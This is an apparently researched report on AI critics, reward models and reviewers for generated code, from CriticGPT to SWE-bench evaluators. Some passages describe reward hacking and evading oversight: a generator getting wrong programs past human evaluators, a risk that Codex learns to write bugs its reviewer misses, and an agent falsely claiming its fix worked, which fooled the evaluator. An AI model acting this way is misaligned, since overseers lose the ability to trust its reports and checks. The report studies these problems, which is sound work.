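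For code, the gap is harder to measure. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A detector that misses so many bugs that critics catch is a poor measure of what a model can detect, and the researchers left the question open.

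### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT (2024) is a GPT-4 model that learned to write critiques through RLHF, the same general method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from programs that contractors had deliberately broken:

1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and describes each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor also runs an existing critic three times to check that it misses the bug at least once.
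2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the broken program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the inserted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it is overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
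4. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The contractors didn't always meet the condition in the first step, but trying to meet it made their bugs noticeably subtler. Twice during the project, the researchers gave them a newer critic to beat.

Inserted bugs make critiques much easier to rate. To rate a critique of an ordinary program, a contractor has to decide whether each claim is true and whether the critique has missed anything, which takes the same skill as reviewing the program. With an inserted bug, the contractor already knows one bug the critique should mention. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when the program had an inserted bug. Another drawback of ordinary programs is that many contain no serious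 bug.

Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse, but the researchers measured this only with GPT-4 in place of the contractors. A known bug also gives the contractor a reference for only part of a critique. The contractor has to judge any other claims without one, so a plausible invented bug might not lower the rating.

### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention any particular bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. CriticGPT's developers control this tradeoff with a search that runs after training. Every comment must begin by quoting part of the program, so the search can force another comment by making the critic start another quotation.

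In the first round, the critic writes four versions of a critique, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then extends each of these in four ways, which gives eight new versions, and the reward model again picks the best two. After four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

reward score + k × number of quoted passages

The developers choose k, the amount added to a critique's reward score for each comment it contains. In a made-up example, one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With k = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising k to 0.3 makes the totals 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one ranks higher.

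McAleese and colleagues tried four values of k, which gave averages of two to five comments, and used four comments as their standard setting. As k rose, the critiques missed fewer problems but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. They don't know which setting is best for collecting training labels, because they would have to repeat the whole RLHF process for each one to find out. The best setting probably depends on the reviewers, since those who can run the program may quickly dismiss a false claim that might lead others to mark down a correct program.

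Training rewards can also set how readily a model claims a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model reads a short Python program and either declares it correct or supplies an input that should make it fail. Declaring a program correct earns 0.3, whether or not it is. An input that makes the program fail earns r, and any other input earns nothing. If the model's input has a probability q of causing a failure, claiming a bug earns q × r on average, which is more than 0.3 only when q is above 0.3/r. With r = 1 the threshold is 30%, and with r = 0.5 it is 60%. Half of the training programs are correct, which keeps the model from learning to call everything buggy.

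### CriticGPT against human reviewers

Contractors compared critiques on two sets of programs. One set contained natural errors, in ChatGPT programs that a contractor had previously rated low while clearly describing the bug. On this set, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's critiques at the same rate. These are overall preferences, so they also reflect style and conciseness.

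On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ChatGPT, the latter without special training, both caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and look things up. A rough extrapolation suggests that a model without critic training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its original training to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

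McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers scored low mainly because they made fewer comments, and next because they didn't know some of the Python libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot. The difference in the number of comments weakens the comparison, since a person who lists two problems will mention fewer bugs than a model that lists four, even if both are equally good at recognizing them. The test bugs also came from the same process as most of CriticGPT's training data. The researchers say that better human reviewers surely exist, but these were the people OpenAI paid to do such work.

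CriticGPT also found problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed it had found a problem serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without critiques, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

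The two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% counts only those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Suppose it had reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, including every one of the 6% that a second contractor would have marked down unaided. Contractors would then have marked down 24% (6/25) of that quarter without reading a critique. CriticGPT would still have been useful for deciding which answers to recheck, but its critiques would have added nothing. The reviewers might also have accepted some false claims, since no one had a reliable record of which answers were flawed.

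Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote reviews that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but rarely added new ones.

A person is a useful filter only if they check the claims. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept most of it and found more minor problems than those working alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* notes that they didn't find a larger number of serious problems or save any time.

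CriticGPT was meant to improve the labels used in RLHF and so produce better models, but McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved labels. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases. This could matter even if the critic reduces the total number of errors. Suppose unaided reviewers wrongly approve 20 programs with unrelated bugs, while reviewers with a critic wrongly approve only ten, all with the same kind of bug. A generator can learn to produce that one kind of bug more easily than it can learn to exploit the 20 unrelated errors.

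### Hard to find but easy to label

In the APPS experiment, the evaluator learned from easy problems and was later applied to hard ones. With inserted bugs, developers can train a critic on hard cases directly, because the person who inserted a bug can reliably label a program that most reviewers would misjudge. The critic then doesn't have to generalize from easy bugs to hard ones of the same kind, though it still has to generalize from inserted bugs to bugs that nobody knows about.

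This method gives reliable labels only for the kinds of bug that contractors understand well enough to plant and describe. It also doesn't help them recognize a correct solution to a problem that is too hard for them.

The main tests of CriticGPT provide little evidence about how well it finds natural bugs that people miss. A contractor had already caught the natural bugs in these tests, and they were easier to find and less severe on average than the inserted bugs. They were therefore easier than the bugs CriticGPT saw in training, though of a different kind. The experiment with "flawless" answers did test for errors that people had missed, but mostly outside code.

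A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to the supervision problem. Contractors saw pairs of ChatGPT programs for difficult competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and showing them a critique of each program made no significant difference.

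McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct program but sampled only one critique of each program. The critic was also an early version without the search. A stronger critic might well get a different result today, since GPT-5.5 found working counterexamples for most of the near misses that Deng and colleagues gave it. But the experiment shows that a critic can do well on bugs inserted into everyday code and still give people no measurable help with hard competition problems.

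The programs were also short, averaging fewer than 400 tokens in the training data. CriticGPT could not look through a repository, and the researchers did not study bugs whose cause is spread over many lines.

### From inserted bugs to natural ones

Training on inserted bugs particularly improved CriticGPT's ability to find bugs of that kind. It learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural errors, partly because it had less training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, it missed fewer natural errors and made fewer false claims. Much of what it learned therefore carried over to natural errors.

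Later work on hardware code suggests that inserted bugs can make reviewers look better than they are. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing code in Verilog, a circuit design language. For 42 designs, it compared natural bugs, which language models had made while writing the code, with bugs inserted by changing a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). These inserted bugs were probably cruder than the ones CriticGPT's contractors wrote, so the difference may be smaller for CriticGPT.

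These reviewers rejected correct modules more often than they missed bugs, 325 times compared with 59 on the full benchmark. Mahmud also found that 94% of their rejections of buggy modules were for the right reason. But Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest models, rejected 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%.

Repairing natural errors can be much harder than repairing inserted ones. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong programs from several sources for the same 127 tasks. Without test results, GPT-5.2 repaired 68% of the programs with bugs inserted by people, but only 20% and 17% of the wrong programs written by two smaller models. With test results, it still repaired 68% of the programs with inserted bugs, and its rates on the smaller models' programs rose to 45% and 50%. People had inserted the bugs by making at most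 four small edits to a correct program, so undoing those edits was enough, whereas a model that wrote a wrong program may have misunderstood the task. CriticGPT's contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT, which should have made their examples look more like a model's ordinary work.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to replace the contractors who insert bugs. This makes bugs cheaper to produce, but not necessarily more realistic. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a model simply told to insert bugs makes superficial one-line changes.

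Choi and colleagues had the opposite problem when they trained one model both to insert bugs and to repair them. They rewarded it for inserting bugs that it could repair only some of the time, which made the bugs harder but also less realistic. After some early progress, the model got worse at repairing bugs made by people. Its average repair rate over four sources of bugs rose only from 25.8% to 29.1%. When they also rewarded similarity to a set of 900 realistic bugs and mixed those bugs into the training, the rate reached 36.1%. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that synthetic bugs chosen for their closeness to real ones were better training data than a larger unfiltered set.

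Another approach is to collect bugs that coding agents introduce by accident. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to add features to existing software and kept the cases where they broke something. Training on 1,200 of these bugs produced slightly better repair models than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. For training a critic, accidental bugs lack the main advantage of inserted ones, which is that the bug is known in advance. The critic's developers would need tests to show that a program fails, and someone would still have to work out why.

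### Critics rewarded for a successful revision

Since 2025, several groups have trained critics without any human ratings. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called CTRL. (This is a different Xie from the one who audited AtCoder's tests.) In CTRL, a generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

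Good critiques are too rare at first for this reward to work well alone. Xie and colleagues therefore have the model write critiques while it can see the test results, train it to produce the same critiques without them, and then apply reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic and the generator it trained with both started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and the training problems came from TACO.

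The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MBPP+ (basic Python exercises), LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. In the last two columns, GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs.

| Critic | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | CodeContests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 30.5 | 7.9 | 32.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 77.8 | 32.1 | 8.4 | 35.4 | 20.2 |
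| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 32.3 | 10.7 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| CTRL | 78.8 | 33.2 | 11.8 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 78.7 | 33.4 | 16.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 |

Part of the gain on CodeContests came from breaking fewer correct programs. With the untrained critic, revision fixed 2.3% of all programs but broke 1.8% that had been correct. With CTRL, it fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%. When a critic reports a bug that doesn't exist, the generator may break a correct program while trying to fix it.

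Xie and colleagues report that the relative gain on CodeContests grew with problem difficulty. Relative gains can exaggerate progress on hard problems, since going from 2% to 4% counts as a doubling, but the absolute gains in the table were also larger on harder benchmarks. Five rounds of critique added about 8 points on CodeContests, 3 on LiveCodeBench and 1 on MBPP+, where the generator had fewer errors to correct. The CodeContests test set has only 165 problems, so 8 points is about 14 problems. The results don't test training on easy problems alone, because the training set, TACO, includes hard competition problems.

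The results with GPT-4o are more relevant to judging code that the evaluator couldn't write. With CTRL's help, GPT-4o solved 25.5% of CodeContests problems, up from 20.6%, although the model CTRL was built from solved only 7.9% without help. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o improved more with the untrained critic than with CTRL.

A successful revision also doesn't prove that the critique was true. If a critic misdescribes the bug but recommends a better algorithm, the generator may start again and succeed, and the critic would still earn full reward. The CTRL critic tends to prompt larger rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.31 with CTRL, compared with 0.48 when the model criticized its own work. This is fine if the aim is a working program, but a human reviewer needs to know whether the claimed bug is real.

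*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows in mathematics experiments that rewarding a critic for revisions can leave it poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, critics became too cautious and left many wrong answers unchanged. Another reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. Critics trained with it pushed for changes too often and caused correct answers to be revised into wrong ones.

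The remedy was to train the critic in two stages. The first rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. The second rewarded successful revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting from what the critic had learned in the first. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, this critic's verdicts were right 85% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained by the CTRL method. Final accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 53.9% with the CTRL critic and 45.7% with no critic. CTRL's results on code also suggest that rewarding revisions does little to improve a critic's judgment. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed bugs and false alarms, the CTRL critic rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in its first stage, where it learned from test results, but only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning on revisions.

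Rewarding only the verdict leaves the explanation unchecked. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives a critique full reward whenever its final judgment is correct, so a critic can earn full reward even if its reason for rejecting a program is false. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also trains the critic to score passing programs above failing ones and to name the type of failure, such as a wrong output or a timeout. The failure type is easy to check by running the program, but it doesn't identify the faulty line. For tasks without tests, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique by the share of revised answers that a judge prefers to the original, so the critic is only as reliable as those preferences.

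Unlike the similarly named *ExecuCritic*, *ExecCritic* (2026) has the critic write its criticism as a test. The critic receives a reward only if the test fails on the faulty software and passes on the corrected version, and the reward is larger the better the test separates correct from incorrect attempts at a repair. A reviewer can run the test instead of trusting a written explanation, but still has to decide whether it checks for the right behavior. During training, running the test on the corrected version settles this. When the critic reviews new code, no corrected version exists, and a test based on a misunderstanding of the task will reject a correct program.

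## Evaluators for changes to whole repositories

The description of a contest problem states everything a program has to do, and the program usually fits on a page. In a repository, a developer proposes a change, or patch, in a pull request, and others review it before merging it into the shared code. Whether a patch is correct can depend on code it doesn't change and on intentions that may not be written down.

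Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a function `escape()` that replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes. One task asks for it to be rewritten using Python's standard library. The new version writes an apostrophe as `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links and has to convert such codes back first. It recognizes only the old code for an apostrophe, so it needs a change too. *Probe to Generate* (2026) shows that a patch without the change to `urlize()` still passes every test, because the developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`.

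SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for changes to whole repositories, is built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a bug report or request with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. A patch counts as correct if it passes these tests and doesn't break the older ones. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

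Nobody appears to have measured how accurately an evaluator trained on contest programs judges repository changes. Such an evaluator would probably do badly without extra tools, because it can't look up functions such as `urlize()` if it reads only the task and the patch. The available evidence comes from evaluators built for repositories and covers smaller shifts, such as to a new coding agent or from benchmark tasks to real use.

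### Faults in repository test suites

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why repository tests accept wrong patches. One is a coverage gap, where no test runs the affected code, as with `urlize()`. The other is a semantic blind spot, where a test runs the code but checks too little. For example, a test may check that a function returns a list but not that the list is in order.

Estimates of how often wrong patches pass depend on the agent and the method of counting. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. It also cites a study of three other systems, in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

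A patch can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback. Maintainers can also reject working code for its style or design, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong.

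Repository tests reject correct patches too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers only one of three problems that the original developers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

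OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

These faults limit what experiments on evaluators can show, because most of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified test results as the answer key. An evaluator that accepts a correct patch without `get_annotation` is marked wrong. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. An evaluator built on a model with similar training data might recognize the correct patch from training instead of judging it.

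Evaluators can also help find faulty tests. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent attempt each of their repository tasks four times. A reviewing agent then read the attempts, the task description, the tests and a reference solution, and judged whether each attempt matched the description. If it found that the tests had accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one, the researchers discarded the task. A model trained on 3,000 of the remaining tasks did better on three benchmarks than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. The filtering had other steps, so the gain doesn't measure the reviewing agent's accuracy.

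### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer checks every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. CriticGPT influenced its design, but Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use because it dealt with simpler tasks.

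Most earlier automatic reviewers received only the diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. Reviewing only the diff is fast, but the changed lines in `escape()` don't show that `urlize()` depends on the old codes. The reviewer will either miss the bug or guess that something elsewhere might break, and many such guesses will be false alarms. A reviewer with access to the repository can search for other code that handles escaped text. If it can also run code, it can give `urlize()` an address that contains an apostrophe and check the resulting link.

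OpenAI had experienced engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Repository access and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, but OpenAI added both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Training the model specifically for review improved it further.

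The engineers' ratings are uncertain. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Trębacz had also dismissed comments on familiar code, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

### When a comment is worth making

Checking a comment takes time, whether or not the comment is true. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want the reviewer to report the findings that maximize

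P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that the author avoids by fixing a real bug, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one, such as a developer who stops reading the reviews. Setting the expression above zero and rearranging it shows how confident the reviewer should be before it comments:

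P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose a bug would waste ten hours, checking a comment about it takes half an hour, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing an hour. The comment is worth making if the chance that it is correct exceeds 1.5/11, or about 14%. If the problem is a misleading name that would waste only half an hour, the threshold is 1.5/1.5, or 100%, so even a comment that is certain to be correct gains nothing.

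The threshold sets the balance between recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports, and precision, the share of its comments that are correct. As with CriticGPT, raising one tends to lower the other. OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision because developers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. Developers can change the balance with written instructions, and may want to because a missed bug matters less in a research notebook than in a payment system.

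OpenAI prioritizes catching errors over avoiding false alarms when an evaluator checks code during the generator's training, unlike when it reviews real code. The evaluator can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code doesn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one evaluator for both training and real code review, because a generator trained to satisfy an oversensitive evaluator might learn overly cautious or stylized habits that make its work worse for people.

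### Reviewing Codex's own code

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both.

The figures are compatible with that conclusion, but they don't measure accuracy directly. An author may act on a false comment, especially if Codex makes the edit, or ignore a correct one. The gap of seven percentage points could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people take less care over code they didn't write. The percentages also don't measure how many of the pull requests without comments contained bugs.

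In a more controlled test, the researchers collected bugs in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different limits on its reasoning. It found a large share even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. But recall was consistently lower on Codex's code than on human-written code, and fell faster as the token budget shrank. A developer who chose a budget from tests on human-written code would therefore overestimate how many of Codex's bugs the reviewer catches.

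The difference may arise because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Codex probably avoids or corrects the bugs it notices easily while writing, so those that remain take it more effort to find. People make a different mix of mistakes, some of which Codex can spot quickly. The bugs in the two test sets may also have differed in difficulty.

This test includes only bugs that had already been found, so missing a bug that the earlier model and its human users also missed doesn't lower the reviewer's score. If the new reviewer reports a bug that isn't in the set, someone has to check whether it is real. Because a related model first reported these bugs, they are probably easier for GPT-5.1-Codex to find than bugs in general, and its recall on all bugs is likely to be lower.

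Sharing a model also creates a risk that Codex will learn in training to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag, much as the generator in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to get wrong programs past human evaluators. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in human and Codex code. That comparison would miss a bug that neither the reviewer nor the pull request's author notices. Trębacz also reports that some developers have started to treat an approval as proof that code is safe.

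### SWE-RM, a reward model for whole runs

A coding agent may take up to a hundred steps on one task, reading files, running commands and editing code. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to evaluate the full record of such a run together with the final patch. The model's input includes the results of commands the agent ran, but the model doesn't run anything itself.

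The researchers collected more than 400,000 runs by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept about 100,000 usable ones from roughly 170 repositories. Tests determined whether each run had solved its task. The reward model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. It learned to answer YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers.

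Shum and colleagues measured the evaluator's quality in three ways. The first column below gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when the evaluator chose among 32 runs. AUC is the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates. If runs with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the gap for those runs is 0.3.

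| Agent | Chosen by SWE-RM | Chosen by model-written tests | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | 48.8% | 44.2% | 0.748 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 62.0% | 54.6% | 0.783 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 74.6% | 67.6% | 0.768 | 0.047 |

With a single attempt, Flash solved 51.6% of the tasks and Max 67.0%, so SWE-RM added about 10 points for Flash and 8 for Max. The AUC figures are harder to interpret because they compare runs across all 500 tasks. A model could raise its AUC by recognizing which tasks are easy, but that would not help it choose among 32 runs on the same task.

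Reward models that improve selection by similar amounts can perform very differently in training. Two early versions of the reward model improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095 and one had three times the calibration error of the other. When they were used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable and eventually led to collapse. Unlike selection, training uses the scores of all the runs.

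In the main reinforcement learning experiment, a generator rewarded by tests alone reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding SWE-RM's score to the test reward raised this to 54.8%. With SWE-RM alone, the generator improved quickly at first but ended up weaker than with the combined reward. A generator trained with a poorer reward model solved 12.0% of SWE-bench Live, another set of tasks, compared with 20.4% for one trained with SWE-RM alone. The poorer model had learned from only 5,000 runs, and both its AUC and its calibration were worse, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

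### Combining a learned score with tests

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied why tests and learned scores fail on repository tasks. Their 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks. Selecting one of the 26 attempts using tests written by another model raised this to 43.7%, and selecting by a learned score raised it to 42.8%. Picking a correct attempt whenever one existed would have solved 64.4%.

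On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the original bug, or had bugs of their own that made them fail on the correct solution. On a few tasks, up to 10% were what Jain and colleagues call toxic, meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

The learned score relied partly on the record of the run, including what the agent had written about its own work. An evaluator given only the patches solved 37.6% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for one given the whole run as well. In one failed run, the agent had written that the fix worked and covered the edge cases, and the evaluator attended most to those passages when it approved the patch. An agent trained against such an evaluator could easily hack the reward by making similar claims.

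Their hybrid first keeps only the patches with the highest learned scores and removes those that break existing features. It then ranks the rest by

number of generated tests passed + learned score

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. If two patches pass eight tests with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and a third passes seven with a score of 0.99, the hybrid picks the one that scored 0.9. The hybrid solved 51.0% of the tasks and closed 55% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, compared with about 30% for either method alone. Adding only the project's existing tests to the learned score gave 47.4%, so those tests contributed much of the gain.

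Another way to judge a patch without running it is to have an agent inspect the repository and write a checklist for the task. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that combining such checklists with generated tests can also work better than either alone. Hybrids take more compute to run, but *LatentSift* (2026) reduced the tokens used for checking by 49% to 62% for three agents by using a filter that needs less compute in the first stage. With 16 attempts per task, selection improved for two of the agents and stayed the same for the third.

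### From benchmarks to real use

OpenHands makes an open-source coding agent and an evaluator for it. It calls the evaluator a critic, but it is a reward model, since it returns a score instead of a written critique. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on about 150,000 pieces of real work, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished.

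Real work rarely comes with tests that can show whether it succeeded. The researchers instead used code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change, but could calculate it for only 4% of cases. To learn from the remaining cases, they had OpenAI's o3 label every case for 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request or tested too little. They then trained the critic to predict both the features and code survival.

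A critic trained only on benchmark runs had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes, no better than guessing. The best critic trained on real work reached 0.69. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the failure to differences between benchmarks and real projects, where goals change along the way and success often means surviving review.

That may be part of the reason, but the benchmark-trained critic also did badly on benchmark tasks. When choosing among eight runs on SWE-bench Verified, it picked a successful one for 45.6% of the tasks where some runs had succeeded and others failed, compared with 57.9% for random choice. It was trained on only 4,238 runs, and Shum and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 5,000 can get worse at selection as the number of candidates grows. A critic trained on more benchmark runs might therefore transfer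 better. Survival also doesn't guarantee correctness, because wrong code can survive if nobody notices the bug.

Selecting runs with the best critic solved 73.8% of the 148 mixed tasks, 15.9 points more than random choice. This is about 24 more tasks, or just under 5 points over the whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues also tested accepting the first run that the critic scored above 0.5. This took an average of 1.35 runs and gained 17.7 points over random choice. That gain is harder to interpret because the benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points by the same measure, despite selecting worse than chance.

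The labels for the 24 features made the critic less dependent on a particular agent. With four runs per task, a critic trained only on survival did 7.0 points better than random selection when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8.1 points worse when it was Claude Opus 4.5. With the feature labels, the critic did better than random for both agents, by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The 2.6-point gain amounts to fewer than four tasks, so the feature labels may have prevented harm without adding much.

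### Predicting the outcome before a run ends

An evaluator could save computing time by recognizing failing runs early. Contextual Early Reward (CER), the method in *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pauses several runs on the same task after a fixed number of steps. A language model compares the unfinished runs and writes weighted criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. It then scores each run, and only the most promising ones continue. The model also receives lessons from similar earlier tasks.

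They compared it with other evaluators on two newer agents. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with eight candidates:

| Evaluator | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands' 2025 critic, after 60 steps | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| SWE-RM, after complete runs | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| CER, after 20 steps | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| CER, after 60 steps | 67.6 | 71.4 |
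| Perfect selection | 76.2 | 78.6 |

CER chose better from the first twenty steps of each run than SWE-RM did from complete runs, and on Nemotron it used 85% fewer tokens. Yao and colleagues think early prediction works because agents often recover from small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a bug. However, CER had an advantage because its lessons came from test results on the other tasks in SWE-bench Verified, many of which involve the same projects.

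SWE-RM added only about 3 points for these agents, compared with 8 to 10 for the Qwen3-Coder models in the original experiments. The new models may not account for the whole drop, because SWE-RM also had fewer candidates to choose from and the agents ran in different software. But SWE-RM learned partly from runs by Qwen3-Coder, so one would expect it to be less accurate on unfamiliar agents. The OpenHands critic in this comparison is an older version trained on benchmark runs, not the one trained on real work.

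CER's lessons also transferred unevenly between agents. On a sample of 100 tasks, lessons from runs by Qwen, the stronger agent, improved judgments of Nemotron's runs by one or two points. For judging Qwen's runs, lessons from Nemotron's runs gave results 5 to 7 points worse than lessons from Qwen's own runs. The sample is small, but the second result suggests that lessons from a weaker generator may not transfer well to judging a stronger one.

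Yao and colleagues also used early scores as a training reward. A 9-billion-parameter generator trained this way averaged 51.6%, compared with 49.7% when trained on complete runs and test results, and its training used about half as many tokens. The method still relied on tests indirectly, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scoring criteria for each training task after seeing the test results of earlier attempts. The researchers show that adding the same amount to every score for a task has no effect on this kind of training, because it compares runs on the same task. Uniformly inflated scores therefore would not cause a collapse like the one Shum and colleagues saw, but ranking runs in the wrong order could.

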